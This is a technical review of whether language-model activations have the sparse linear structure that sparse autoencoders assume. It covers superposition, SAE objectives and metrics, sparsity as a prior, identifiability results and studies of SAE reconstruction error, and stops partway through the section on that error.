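# Do language-model activations have the sparse linear structure that sparse autoencoders assume?

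## What sparse autoencoders assume about activations

A language model is a neural network that predicts text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. The network represents each token as a long list of numbers, which the layers update in turn. The list for one token at one layer is an activation. Much of the research is on activations in the residual stream, the running total that all layers read from and add to.

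A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a network with one hidden layer that researchers train to reconstruct a language model's activations by adding up a few vectors from a large learned set, called the dictionary. If activations really are sums of this kind, the dictionary may be a list of the things that the language model represents. But as Shi, Li and colleagues (2026) point out in *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, training produces a dictionary and a reconstruction even if activations lack this structure. A working SAE is therefore weak evidence that they have it.

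### Neurons, superposition and linear directions

Each number in an activation is called a neuron if the layer applies a nonlinear function to it individually. Single neurons rarely have single meanings. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton et al., 2023) describes one in a small language model that responds to academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text. Such neurons are called polysemantic. There is even less reason to interpret the numbers in the residual stream one by one, because one could rotate the whole space and undo the rotation in the weights that follow without changing the model's outputs.

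Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) proposed an explanation in *Toy Models of Superposition*. A feature here is any variable that the network represents, such as whether the text is in French. A space of *n* dimensions has only *n* directions at right angles to each other, but exponentially many that are almost at right angles. A network can therefore represent more features than it has dimensions, which is called superposition. This causes some interference, because when one feature is present, the features with overlapping directions appear to be slightly present too.

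*Toy Models of Superposition* trained small networks to compress five features into two dimensions and reconstruct them through a ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero. When the features were usually present, the network kept only the two most important, at right angles. When each feature was absent 80% of the time, it kept four, arranged as two pairs of opposite directions. At 90%, it kept all five, arranged in a pentagon. Rare features are seldom active together, so the interference between them causes little error.

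Polysemantic neurons do not prove superposition, however. Features at right angles to each other also produce polysemantic neurons if their directions do not line up with the neurons. Bricken and colleagues describe another cause. Suppose a network has one neuron, which is either on or off, and must predict the next token from four mutually exclusive features. The prediction loss is about 0.8 if the neuron fires for only one feature and about 0.7 if it fires for two, so training favours the polysemantic neuron even though nothing is in superposition.

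Elhage and colleagues' account of superposition assumes the linear representation hypothesis, the claim that activations are sums of feature directions, each scaled by how strongly its feature is present. Lee, Canby and colleagues (2026), in *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, distinguish a strong version, in which all the features a network uses are directions, from a weak one, in which some are. One counterexample is enough to refute the strong version, but the weak one is almost impossible to refute. They counted 2 new papers using the term in 2022 and 447 in 2025, and a substantial share of the literature assumes the hypothesis without testing it.

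Whether activations appear linear can also depend on which feature researchers test. In a network that had learned the board game Othello, simple linear classifiers were only 62–75% accurate at distinguishing black stones from white ones, but 99% accurate at distinguishing the current player's stones from the opponent's.

### The assumed model

Put together, these ideas amount to a recipe for producing an activation *x*:

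$$x = b + \sum_{i=1}^{M} a_i f_i + \varepsilon$$

Here *b* is a constant offset, each *f*ᵢ is a direction of length one, *a*ᵢ is the strength of feature *i* on this token, and *ε* is whatever remains. Rajamanoharan, Conmy and colleagues (2024) state the conditions in *Improving Dictionary Learning with Gated Sparse Autoencoders*. There are far more directions (*M*) than dimensions (*n*), the directions are the same for all inputs, no *a*ᵢ is negative, and only a few are above zero on any given input.

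Sparsity makes it possible to work backwards from *x* to the feature strengths, even though there are more unknowns than equations. For example, suppose two features lie on a single line, one pointing right and the other left, so that *x* = *a*₁ − *a*₂. If the two are almost never present together, *x* gives *a*₁ when it is positive, and −*x* gives *a*₂ when *x* is negative. A ReLU computes this, and the share of each feature's variance it leaves unexplained shrinks towards zero as the features become rarer. Shi and colleagues note that the best purely linear readout leaves at least half of each feature's variance unexplained, however rare the features are.

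In a trained language model, the directions are also unknown. *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models* (2023) argues that if superposition arises only for sparse features, then finding them is an older problem called sparse dictionary learning, the search for a set of directions such that every data point is a weighted sum of a few of them.

### The autoencoder and its metrics

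An SAE attacks that problem with two simple maps. Lieberum, Rajamanoharan and colleagues (2024), in *Gemma Scope*, write them in what is now the standard form:

$$z = \sigma(W_{\text{enc}}\,x + b_{\text{enc}}), \qquad \hat{x} = W_{\text{dec}}\,z + b_{\text{dec}}$$

The encoder turns the activation *x* into a long vector *z*, and the decoder turns *z* back into an estimate of *x*. Each entry of *z*, together with the column of *W*<sub>dec</sub> that it multiplies, is a latent. Lieberum and colleagues chose that word to keep the learned units apart from the language model's own features, which a latent may or may not match. Training minimises

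$$\|x - \hat{x}\|^2 + \lambda\, S(z)$$

where *S* penalises activity in *z* and *λ* sets how much that matters; one can read the penalty as a prior, a presumption about the hidden variables before any data arrive.

The function *σ* and the penalty *S* together enforce sparsity, commonly in one of three ways. ReLU sets negative entries to zero, and an L1 penalty, the sum of the entries, pushes many of the others to zero. TopK keeps the *k* largest entries and zeroes the rest, so it needs no penalty. JumpReLU zeroes any entry below a threshold learned separately for each latent, and its penalty counts the nonzero entries.

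The L1 penalty grows with a latent's value, so it makes active latents too small. For example, if the right value for a latent is 1 and *λ* is 1, the loss is lowest when the latent's value is ½. TopK and JumpReLU largely avoid this shrinkage.

Some dictionary learning algorithms are more powerful than sparse autoencoders. Bricken and colleagues preferred the autoencoder partly because it scales to billions of data points, and partly because a more powerful method might recover features that the language model itself could not extract, since the model's layers are much like the encoder.

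Three numbers describe a trained SAE. Its width is the number of latents, and its L0 is the average number active per token. Its fraction of variance unexplained (FVU) is the squared reconstruction error divided by the variance of the activations, which is the squared error from always predicting the mean. Explained variance is one minus the FVU.

A small case shows all three. Take a four-dimensional activation *x* = (3, 2, 1, 0) and a dictionary of six directions: the four coordinate axes, (½, ½, ½, ½) and (½, −½, ½, −½). The width is 6. Let the encoder multiply *x* with each direction and subtract 1, which gives 2, 1, 0, −1, 2 and 0. TopK with *k* = 2 keeps the first and fifth latents, both at 2, and the decoder returns

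$$2\,(1,0,0,0) + 2\,(\tfrac12,\tfrac12,\tfrac12,\tfrac12) = (3,1,1,1)$$

The error is (0, 1, 0, −1), with a squared length of 2. If the mean activation is zero, guessing the mean gives a squared error of 14, the squared length of *x*. The FVU is then 2/14, or about 0.14, at an L0 of 2. (On real data, one averages the error and the variance over many tokens before dividing.) JumpReLU with thresholds of 1.5 gives the same result. A plain ReLU also keeps the second latent, at 1, and returns (3, 2, 1, 1), so its FVU drops to 0.07 and its L0 rises to 3.

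The two chosen directions overlap, so each reading is 3 when the correct strength is 2. The encoder's bias subtracts 1 to remove this interference.

An SAE's FVU means little without its L0 and width. Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2024) point out in *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* that an infinitely wide SAE with one active latent per token could reconstruct any activations perfectly, by having a direction for every possible point, without revealing any structure in them.

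### Claims that can fail separately

The recipe for *x* bundles several claims about language models, and evidence against one of them need not touch the others.

Sparse autoencoders assume that an activation is a sum of vectors, one for each feature present. A feature's vector does not depend on which other features are present, and it gets longer in the same direction as the feature gets stronger. Chris Olah, in Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2024), treats these properties as the deep part of the linear representation hypothesis. He writes that without them, much of the field's work would be "back to the drawing board".

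Sparse autoencoders assume that each feature has one direction. Olah concedes that the 2022 definition did not separate this property from additivity, although a feature could occupy a plane, or trace a curve within it, and still add to the other features. *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?* (Bhalla, Fel and colleagues, 2026) treats a single direction as a special case of a curved surface. Olah thinks most interpretability work could adapt to such features with little change. SAEs are harder to adapt because each latent has exactly one direction, so a feature that needs a plane must use several latents.

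SAEs assume that few features are active on any one token. The early support for this was indirect. Bricken and colleagues cited a long-standing hypothesis that many natural variables are sparse, and the handful of features then known in language models, though they admitted that their understanding of those features was limited. A trained SAE's L0 can't show whether the assumption is true, because researchers control L0 by setting *k* or *λ*. With *k* = 32, for example, the SAE uses 32 latents for a comma and 32 for a word in a dense legal clause.

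Sparse autoencoders assume that the part of an activation they fail to reconstruct is small and has no structure. The loss measures only the size of this error, so a patterned error adds as much to it as random noise of the same size. Gao and colleagues fitted a curve to how the error falls with width, and the fit improved substantially when they included a part of the error that never goes away. They suggested that activations may contain other kinds of structure, with unstructured noise as the extreme case. Part of the error may also come from ordinary features that are too rare for the dictionary to have learned. Olah's example is a dictionary of 13 million latents that had entries for some San Francisco neighbourhoods but apparently none for the small coffee shops that Claude, Anthropic's language model, could discuss.

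Sparse autoencoders (SAEs) assume that tokens can be treated one at a time. Lieberum and colleagues collected activations from running text, shuffled them in buckets of about a million, and trained on batches of 4,096. The loss doesn't connect a token to its neighbours. But a language model computes each activation partly from the tokens before it, and a feature such as the topic of a paragraph can persist for hundreds of tokens. The SAE has to detect that feature separately at each token.

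Even if all of these claims hold, an SAE may learn the wrong dictionary. The data must also determine the directions uniquely, apart from harmless changes such as reordering, and Shi and colleagues stress that accurate reconstruction does not establish uniqueness. The claims also do not require features to make sense to people. Lewis Smith's 2024 essay *the strong feature hypothesis could be wrong* distinguishes linearity from interpretability. Activations could be perfectly linear in directions that nobody can name, or they could consist of nameable features combined in a more complicated way than a sum.

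### Why the picture persuaded people

The early evidence for sparse linear structure was mostly that people could interpret the latents. In October 2023 Bricken and colleagues, at Anthropic, trained SAEs on a 512-neuron layer of a one-layer language model and examined one dictionary of 4,096 latents in detail. They argued that the typical latent was interpretable and that several latents tracked specific functions that no single neuron tracked. They took what they called an agnostic position on whether language models are fundamentally made of features or features are only a convenient description after the fact. A month earlier, *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models* had reported similar results on small models, including a latent for words beginning with "w".

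In 2024, researchers applied sparse autoencoders to large commercial models. A team at Anthropic found a latent for the Golden Gate Bridge in Claude 3 Sonnet, and increasing its activation steered the model's text towards the bridge. This is stronger evidence than an interpretable latent alone, because it shows that the direction affects the model's output. But it is evidence about only one direction, and it supports only the weak version of the linear representation hypothesis. The largest Claude 3 Sonnet dictionary had 34 million latents, of which about 12 million ever fired. Gao and colleagues at OpenAI trained a dictionary with 16 million latents on GPT-4, and only 7% of them were dead.

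Public releases followed. Gemma Scope, which Google DeepMind published in August 2024, covers every layer of two Gemma 2 models with more than 400 SAEs and over 30 million latents in total, at widths from about 16,000 to a million. By June 2026 He, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Discovering Millions of Interpretable Features with Sparse Autoencoders*, could compare five such suites:

| Suite | Language models | Main widths | Activation rule |
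|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Scope | Llama 3.1 8B | 32K, 128K | TopK |
| Gemma Scope | Gemma 2 | 16K to 256K | JumpReLU |
| Gemma Scope 2 | Gemma 3 | 16K to 256K | JumpReLU |
| Qwen-Scope | Qwen3, Qwen3.5 | 32K to 80K | TopK |
| Qwen3-Instruct SAE | Qwen3, instruction-tuned | 16K, 65K | JumpReLU |

The newer suites apply the method to more models but do not use wider dictionaries. Lieberum and colleagues caution that many of Gemma Scope's 30 million latents probably overlap, so dictionary widths are not estimates of how many features a language model has. Rajamanoharan and colleagues expect a faithful, sparse and readable decomposition to be useful even if the language model represents some of its computation nonlinearly. Their case for the method therefore does not depend on the superposition hypothesis.

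## Sparsity as a prior, compared with the factorized priors of disentanglement

Minimising an SAE's squared error plus its sparsity penalty is the same as finding the most probable latents, given a prior under which most latents are near zero. Machine learning researchers had already used a convenient prior to look for hidden variables in the late 2010s, when they trained networks to separate the factors behind images, such as an object's size and position, with a prior that made the factors independent. A theorem and an experiment with more than 12,000 models then showed that such a prior could not separate the factors by itself.

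### From penalty to prior

Let *x* be an activation with the offset *b* already subtracted, and let *W* be the decoder's matrix of directions. Suppose that *x* is *Wz* plus Gaussian noise, with variance σ² in every dimension. The probability of *x* given *z* is then

$$p(x \mid z) \propto \exp\!\left(-\frac{\|x - Wz\|^2}{2\sigma^2}\right)$$

Suppose also that the prior on *z* is proportional to exp(−*α S*(*z*)), where *S* is the sparsity penalty and *α* its strength. By Bayes' rule, the probability of *z* given *x* is proportional to the product of the two. Its negative logarithm is

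$$-\log p(z \mid x) = \frac{\|x - Wz\|^2}{2\sigma^2} + \alpha\, S(z) + \text{constant}$$

Multiplying by 2σ² gives the SAE loss with *λ* = 2σ²*α* and does not move the minimum. The *z* that minimises the loss is therefore the most probable one, called the maximum a posteriori estimate. If σ² is ½, the prior is exp(−*λ S*(*z*)). In general, a larger *λ* can mean noisier activations or a stronger assumption of sparsity, and the loss is the same in either case.

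Under this reading, the L1 penalty shrinks latents because the prior pulls them all towards zero. With *λ* = 1, a latent whose correct value is 0.4 comes out at exactly 0. The L1 prior is a continuous density, so it gives an exact zero no probability. The zeros come from picking the single most probable value, and they would appear even if every feature were slightly present on every token.

The L1 penalty is a sum over latents, and the exponential of a sum is a product:

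$$\exp\Big(-\alpha \sum_j |z_j|\Big) = \prod_j \exp(-\alpha |z_j|)$$

Each factor is a Laplace distribution, which has a sharp peak at zero and longer tails than a Gaussian, and a ReLU keeps only its positive half. Because the prior has a separate factor for each latent, it treats the latents as independent, so an active latent for French text doesn't make a latent for Paris more likely to be active. The factors are also identical, so under this prior a latent for a rare disease is active as often as one for commas. *Priors in Time* (Lubana, Rager et al., 2025) derives a different prior for TopK, which allows exactly *k* active latents and makes every set of *k* equally likely.

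The training loss also adds up over tokens, so the same step gives

$$p(z_1, \ldots, z_T) = \prod_{t=1}^{T} p(z_t)$$

The prior treats the tokens of a text as independent draws from one distribution.

The derivation is about the best *z* for a given dictionary, which an SAE's encoder only approximates. Nelson, Karaletsos and Locatello (2026), in *Toward Identifiable Sparse Autoencoders*, suspect that the encoder is too simple to find the best *z* even when the dictionary is right.

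### The β-VAE and its rotated twin

Researchers call a representation disentangled if a change in one factor behind the data changes only one of its latents. The main tool for learning such representations was the variational autoencoder (VAE). It differs from an SAE in having few latents, several layers in both encoder and decoder, and an encoder that outputs a probability distribution *q*(*z*|*x*) instead of a single *z*. The version called β-VAE maximises

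$$\mathbb{E}_{q(z \mid x)}\big[\log p(x \mid z)\big] - \beta\, D_{KL}\big(q(z \mid x)\,\|\,p(z)\big)$$

The expectation measures reconstruction quality, and under Gaussian noise it is the negative squared error up to scale and a constant. *D*<sub>KL</sub> measures how far the encoder's distribution is from the prior *p*(*z*), a Gaussian with independent coordinates, each with mean 0 and variance 1. Setting *β* to 1 gives the ordinary VAE. *Understanding disentangling in β-VAE* (2018) explains that values above 1 push the encoder's distribution more strongly towards this prior. Well-chosen values give more disentangled latents, but often worse reconstruction.

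Like the SAE loss, this objective trades reconstruction against a prior that factorizes over latents. The trouble with the Gaussian prior is visible in two dimensions. Suppose that images show a square, that *z*₁ sets its horizontal position and *z*₂ its size, and that both are independent standard Gaussians. Their joint density is

$$p(z_1, z_2) = \frac{1}{2\pi} \exp\!\left(-\frac{z_1^2 + z_2^2}{2}\right)$$

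It depends only on the distance from the origin, so the cloud of points is round. Now turn the axes by 45 degrees:

$$\hat z_1 = \frac{z_1 + z_2}{\sqrt 2}, \qquad \hat z_2 = \frac{z_2 - z_1}{\sqrt 2}$$

The rotation preserves the squared distance from the origin, so the new variables are also independent standard Gaussians. A second decoder can undo the rotation and then draw images from (*z*₁, *z*₂) as the original does. It produces the same images with the same probabilities, but raising *ẑ*₁ now moves the square to the right and enlarges it. Researchers therefore cannot tell the two decoders apart from the images, however many they collect.

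Locatello, Bauer and colleagues (2018) proved in *Challenging Common Assumptions in the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* that this problem is general. Suppose *z* has two or more coordinates and its density is a product of one density per coordinate. Then infinitely many invertible functions *f* give *f*(*z*) the same distribution as *z* while making every coordinate of *f*(*z*) depend on every coordinate of *z* almost everywhere. A method that uses only the data cannot distinguish a model with latents *z* from one with latents *f*(*z*), so the representation it learns must be entangled with respect to at least one of them.

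The theorem also covers priors that are not rotationally symmetric. The proof passes each coordinate through its own cumulative distribution function to make it uniform, converts the uniform variables to Gaussians, rotates them, and reverses the earlier steps. The result is a nonlinear function that mixes the coordinates but leaves their joint distribution unchanged. This works for Laplace variables as well as uniform ones, so replacing the Gaussian prior with a sparse one is not enough to avoid the theorem.

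Locatello and colleagues concluded that disentanglement may still be possible in practice, but that it requires inductive biases in both the method and the data. The method must favour certain solutions, and the process that generated the data must match those solutions. In an SAE, the sparsity penalty and the linear decoder supply the method's bias. Whether language-model activations match that bias is an empirical question.

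### Twelve thousand models

Locatello and colleagues trained β-VAE and five related methods on seven sets of simple images with known factors. They ran each method at six regularisation strengths, with 50 random seeds per strength, and used the same architecture and ten latents throughout. They used six metrics to score how well the latents matched the true factors.

As regularisation grew, the penalties mostly made latents sampled from the encoder's distribution less dependent on one another, as intended. But researchers use the mean of that distribution as the representation, and the means generally became more dependent, except with a method that directly penalises correlations between them.

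The choice of method explained only 37% of the variance in the disentanglement scores. Method and regularisation strength together explained 59%, and the random seed accounted for the rest. In many cases a run with a bad setting and a lucky seed scored higher than a run with a good setting and an unlucky seed.

The study also found no way to pick the good models without labels. Reconstruction error and other label-free scores were not consistently related to disentanglement. Settings chosen on one data set transferred poorly to others. The setting with the best score under one seed matched or beat a randomly chosen model 80.7% of the time on the same data set and metric, but only 59.3% of the time on a different data set, and 54.9% when the metric changed as well. The metrics were only mildly correlated on some data sets, and *A Sober Look at the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations*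 (2020), a longer version of the study, stresses that they do not always agree on what counts as disentangled.

Locatello and colleagues also tested whether disentanglement helps a classifier learn from fewer examples. They compared how accurately the classifier recovered the true factors after 100 training examples and after 10,000. Higher disentanglement scores did not reliably mean that it needed fewer examples. They warn against reading too much into this result, since none of the methods disentangled reliably. The images were also toy-like, and other settings might have favoured particular methods.

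SAE researchers are in a harder position because nobody has a list of a language model's true features to score a dictionary against. They must choose among trained SAEs roughly as Locatello and colleagues would have had to choose among their 12,000 models without labels.

### How sparse codes can escape

SAEs need both a linear decoder and sparsity to avoid the theorem. For Laplace variables, the mixing functions in the proof are nonlinear. Composing one with a linear decoder gives a nonlinear decoder, which an SAE cannot represent. But a linear decoder alone does not help with Gaussian variables, because the rotation in the example of the square is linear.

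Independent component analysis tries to recover independent signals from mixtures of them, such as two voices recorded by two microphones. Pierre Comon showed in 1994 that if the mixing is linear and the signals are not Gaussian, the data determine the signals up to their order and scale. Locatello and colleagues note that such results are in general unobtainable when the mixing is nonlinear.

An example with two sparse features shows why. Suppose each is present on 10% of tokens, independently, and is otherwise exactly zero. Then 81% of the points are at the origin, 18% are on one of the two feature axes and only 1% are anywhere else. Turning the axes by 45 degrees gives each point that was on a feature axis two nonzero coordinates instead of one, and the mean L0 rises from 0.20 to 0.38. The L1 penalty also rises, from 1 for the point (1, 0) to 1.41 for the same point in the turned axes,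 (0.71, −0.71). The Gaussian prior's penalty is ½ in both cases.

If activations formed a round Gaussian cloud instead, an SAE would still learn a dictionary and reach a low L0. But rotating its encoder and decoder together would give another SAE with the same error and L0, so the learned directions would be as arbitrary as the axes in the example of the square.

### More features than dimensions

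Independent component analysis in its basic form needs at least as many measurements as signals, whereas SAEs look for more features than there are dimensions. Sparsity can still make the answer unique. Let the columns of *W* have length one, and let the coherence *μ* be the largest overlap (absolute inner product) between two different columns. A code with at most *k* nonzero entries is then unique if

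$$\mu < \frac{1}{2k-1}$$

The proof is short. Suppose that *z* and *z′* both have at most *k* nonzero entries and that *Wz* = *Wz′*. Their difference *v* has at most 2*k* nonzero entries, and *Wv* = 0. Let *v*<sub>j</sub> be its largest entry in absolute value, and take the inner product of *Wv* with column *w*<sub>j</sub>:

$$0 = v_j + \sum_{i \neq j} v_i \langle w_j, w_i \rangle$$

The sum has at most 2*k* − 1 nonzero terms, each no larger than *μ*|*v*<sub>j</sub>|, so |*v*<sub>j</sub>| is at most (2*k* − 1)*μ*|*v*<sub>j</sub>|. If *μ* is below the bound, *v*<sub>j</sub> must be zero, so the two codes are the same.

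When the data are not sparse enough for the dictionary to make codes unique, the prior determines which code is chosen. For example, a dictionary with the three directions (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.71, 0.71) has *μ* = 0.71. Codes with one active latent are unique because the bound on *μ* for *k* = 1 is 1. For *k* = 2 the bound is ⅓, and the point (2, 1) has two codes. One is twice the first direction plus the second, and the other is the first direction plus 1.41 times the third. The L1 penalty is 3 for the first code and 2.41 for the second, so it favours the second even if the language model built the point from the first.

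Real SAEs are well outside this guarantee. Nelson and colleagues trained SAEs with 4,096 latents and *k* = 40 on the 768-dimensional activations of Pythia-160M, a small open language model. At *k* = 40, the guarantee requires a coherence below 1/79, or about 0.013. But any 4,096 unit vectors in 768 dimensions include a pair that overlaps by at least 0.0325, so even an ideal dictionary of this size could meet the condition only up to *k* = 15.

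The coherence bound is stricter than necessary because it assumes the worst case, in which every overlap is as large as possible and all of them add up. *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features* (Peng, Kleinberg and Garg, 2026) uses the weaker condition that, for some fixed *γ* > 0, ‖*Wv*‖ ≥ *γ*‖*v*‖ for every vector *v* with at most 2*k* nonzero entries. *W* therefore maps no nonzero vector of this kind to zero, which is enough to make *k*-sparse codes unique. Random directions satisfy the condition with high probability if *k* is small enough, even when there are far more directions than dimensions.

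In practice the dictionary is also unknown, but Peng and colleagues proved that the data can determine it. They assume that some dictionary with *M* directions reproduces every activation exactly with at most *K* active features, and that every combination of *K* features occurs in the data with enough variety in their strengths. Any other exact dictionary that satisfies their condition then cannot use fewer than *K* features per input, and if it has fewer than *M* directions, some input needs at least 2*K* of them. They remark that this conclusion is so strong that one could take it as evidence against the linear representation hypothesis, since SAEs trained with different seeds learn different latents.

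They reconcile the two by arguing that a dictionary too small to hold every feature still recovers the most common ones, and that larger dictionaries recover more. They tested this by training SAEs with 512 to 131,072 latents on 90 million texts, using two embedding models, which turn a whole text into one vector. About 70% of the directions in the SAEs with 4,096 latents had a close match (cosine similarity of at least 0.7) in every larger SAE. SAEs trained on different collections of text shared 26–59% of their directions. For principal component analysis, which finds the directions of greatest variance, the overlap was at most 15%.

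A round Gaussian cloud could not produce this agreement, so the data do constrain these dictionaries. But the agreement does not show that the data are sparse, because clusters of similar texts could also lead different SAEs to learn the same directions. The result is also for vectors of whole texts, not for the activations of single tokens.

### When the data are not sparse

All of these guarantees assume sparsity. *Taming Polysemanticity in LLMs* (2025) proves that the data determine the features if, among other conditions, each data point contains at most a fixed number of them. Without sparsity, isolating single features becomes much harder or impossible. The main recovery theorem in *On the Limits of Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) is narrower. It applies in the limit of extreme sparsity, where an input almost never contains more than one feature. In that limit, the SAE recovers the true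 features if the dictionary is wide enough and no two feature directions have a positive inner product.

Sparsity is not sufficient either. Nelson and colleagues proved that, for some dictionaries, whenever one sparse encoder reconstructs the data well, there is another sparse encoder that does so equally well with different latents active on some inputs. Two SAEs could therefore learn the same directions and still assign different features to the same token.

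Their measurements on Pythia-160M suggest this kind of instability. They trained TopK SAEs that differed only in the random seed, then matched latents between them. The matched directions had an average cosine similarity of 0.81, but the sets of active latents on a given token overlapped by only 40% (shared latents divided by all latents active in either SAE). Letting latents take negative values raised the overlap to 63% but slightly increased the reconstruction error. We can't tell from these results whether activations are sparse, because ordinary TopK SAEs also disagreed between seeds on synthetic data that Nelson and colleagues built from sparse codes.

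### When the best dictionary mixes features

Even if the features are sparse, the best SAE need not give each of them its own latent. Mencattini, Montagna and Locatello (2026), in *The Rate-Distortion-Polysemanticity Tradeoff in SAEs*, borrow their terms from the theory of data compression. The rate is the number of active latents per token (L0), and the distortion is the squared reconstruction error. They add a third quantity, polysemanticity, which depends on the true feature directions *f*<sub>ℓ</sub>. For a dictionary with *m* directions *w*<sub>i</sub> it is

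$$P = \frac{1}{m} \sum_{i=1}^{m} \Big(1 - \max_{\ell} \cos^2(w_i, f_\ell)\Big)$$

*P* is 0 if every latent points along one feature. A latent halfway between two perpendicular features contributes ½ to the average.

Their most general result is that requiring a lower *P* can never improve the best achievable rate at a given distortion, or the best distortion at a given rate. This holds without any assumptions about the features, because a stricter requirement only removes candidates from the set of allowed SAEs. For the same reason, the result doesn't establish how much worse the rate or distortion becomes, if at all.

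They calculate the error under strong assumptions. Features are perpendicular and do not vary in strength when present, the SAE has no offsets, and each latent's direction is an unweighted sum of feature directions. The squared error on a token is then the number of features the SAE leaves out plus the number it wrongly adds.

Consider three features, A, B and C, and an SAE with only two latents, both of which may be active at once. Suppose that C is present alone on 20% of tokens, A and B together on 12%, A alone on 4% and B alone on 4%. The other 60% contain none of them. Three of the possible dictionaries compare as follows:

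| What the two latents represent | Squared error | L0 |
|---|---|---|
| B; C | 0.16 | 0.36 |
| A; B | 0.20 | 0.32 |
| A and B together; C | 0.08 | 0.32 |

The mixed dictionary halves the error of the best unmixed one and uses fewer latents. Mencattini and colleagues derive an inequality for this case, showing that merging A with B beats representing B and dropping A whenever A is present on more than half of the tokens that contain B. Here A is present on 75% of them.

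The features in this example are sparse, at about half a feature per token, so the SAE's central assumption holds, but the dictionary still mixes them. A third latent would solve the problem here because each feature could have its own. But a tight sparsity limit can cause mixing even with three latents. If only one latent can be active per token, separate latents for A, B and C leave an error of 0.12, because they miss one feature whenever A and B occur together. Latents for A-with-B, A and C reduce the error to 0.04.

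Mencattini and colleagues stress that the cause is co-occurrence, not correlation. In the two-latent case, merging can be advantageous even when A and B are independent, but only if A is present on more than half of all tokens. When the features are rare, merging is advantageous only if they are strongly associated.

They also trained TopK SAEs on synthetic data with 20 features in six dimensions and about 0.6 features per sample. They varied *k* from 1 to 8, added a polysemanticity penalty of varying strength, and used seven seeds. Tightening the limit on any one of rate, distortion and polysemanticity worsened the trade-off between the other two. Twenty directions cannot all be perpendicular in six dimensions, so the pattern held without the assumption that features are perpendicular. In another small run, an SAE's latents started almost unmixed and rotated towards mixed directions as its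 error fell.

On real language models nobody knows the true features, so researchers use substitutes for *P*. Mencattini and colleagues checked nine of them on existing SAEs for Gemma. They expect an SAE with both lower rate and lower distortion than another to be more polysemantic. For TopK SAEs, the score in which a language model judges how interpretable latents are gave the opposite order in 89% of such pairs, compared with 50% for a random score. The best of the nine, which tests how well a few latents can identify known concepts, gave the opposite order in 35% of pairs. Mencattini and colleagues take this as evidence that the scores do not track polysemanticity. However, their theorem constrains the best SAE at each budget, so the results could also arise because trained SAEs fall short of that best by different amounts.

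Mencattini and colleagues conclude that reducing polysemanticity without worsening rate or distortion requires changing the training data. Peng and colleagues are more optimistic about training larger SAEs with a suitable number of active latents. In the embedding models they studied, a latent for words beginning with "a" became harder to find as the dictionary grew, then easier again at the largest widths. The dip disappeared when they gave the smaller SAEs as many active latents as the largest ones, which suggests that too few active latents had caused it. In both accounts, though, no SAE can separate two features that always occur together.

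Both accounts assume that activations are sparse. We have to measure whether a language model's activations are, and the L0 of a trained SAE cannot answer the question. Better evidence is how much of the real activations a sparse code fails to reconstruct, and whether that error looks like noise.

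## The reconstruction error that remains

The reconstruction error *e* = *x* − *x̂* is the part of an activation *x* that an SAE fails to reconstruct, and it can be large. Shi and colleagues report that Anthropic's three SAEs for Claude 3 Sonnet explained at least 65% of the variance, which leaves up to 35% in *e*. Li (2026) found in *Sparse Autoencoder Attribution Graphs Are Decided at the Margin* that public TopK SAEs for the much smaller Pythia models leave 6–17% unexplained.

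If *e* were unstructured noise, it would be the *ε* in the assumed model, and a sparse sum could still describe the rest of the activation. If *e* has structure, either the dictionary is incomplete or activations contain something that a sparse sum cannot express. Engels, Smith and Tegmark (2024) published the first systematic study of this error, which researchers had nicknamed dark matter, in *Decomposing The Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders*. They found that a linear function of the activation predicts much of it.

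### Predicting the error

Engels and colleagues used 329 public SAEs from Gemma Scope and Llama Scope, trained on Gemma 2 2B, Gemma 2 9B and Llama 3.1 8B. They ran 300 texts of 1,024 tokens through the models and dropped the first 200 tokens of each because SAEs reconstruct those more easily. That left about 247,000 activations. They fitted linear regressions on 150,000 of them and measured R², the share of the target's variance that a prediction explains, on the other 97,000.

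One regression predicts the squared length of the error from the activation:

$$\|e\|^2 \approx u^\top x + c$$

The vector *u* and the constant *c* are the same for every token. The R² was typically between 0.70 and 0.95, but lower in the first and last few layers. Other predictors, such as token identity, the number of active latents and the length of the activation, did worse everywhere except in the first few layers, where token identity did better.

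It is odd that a linear function predicts the error's squared length so well, since a squared length is a sum of squares. Engels and colleagues explain this by supposing that the error is a sum of features the SAE has not learned. Suppose the dictionary lacks two features at right angles to each other and to everything else. When present, *f*₁ always has strength 2 and *f*₂ always has strength 3. Let *u* be 2*f*₁ + 3*f*₂. On a token with only *f*₁, the error's squared length and *u*<sup>⊤</sup>*x* both equal 4. On a token with both features, they equal 13. The prediction gets worse if the strengths vary. For example, if they follow a Poisson distribution with mean 1, the best R² is 0.82.

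Engels and colleagues also found that a linear function predicts the squared length of *x* almost perfectly, which they call reassuring for the linear representation hypothesis. But this result does not require sparse features. In a Gaussian cloud centred far from the origin, the longest vectors extend furthest in the direction of the mean, so a linear function predicts their squared length well. If the cloud has the same variance in every direction and the squared length of its mean is five times its total variance, the linear function has an R² of 10/11, or 0.91.

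Another regression predicts the whole error vector, using a matrix *B*:

$$e \approx Bx + c$$

A missing feature *f* at right angles to all the others gives an error of exactly (*f*<sup>⊤</sup>*x*)*f*, which is a linear function of *x*. Engels and colleagues fitted a linear map *B* to predict the error from *x*, with an R² between 0.15 and 0.72, which fell as width and L0 increased. Gemma Scope reconstructions are about 10% shorter than the original activations, so the researchers checked whether *B* merely corrected for this shrinkage. If it did, the predicted error would point in the same direction as *x*, but the cosine similarity between the two was only about 0.5.

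Engels and colleagues summarise this result by saying that about half of the error vector is linearly predictable. Shi and colleagues point out that the R² is an average over coordinates, which need not equal the share of the total error that the regression explains. Suppose the error has a variance of 9 in one coordinate and 1 in another, and the regression explains 90% of the first and 10% of the second. The average R² is 0.5, but the regression explains 82% of the total variance.

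The remaining regression uses the error of a small SAE to predict the error of a larger one on the same token:

$$\|e_{\text{large}}\|^2 \approx c\,\|e_{\text{small}}\|^2 + d$$

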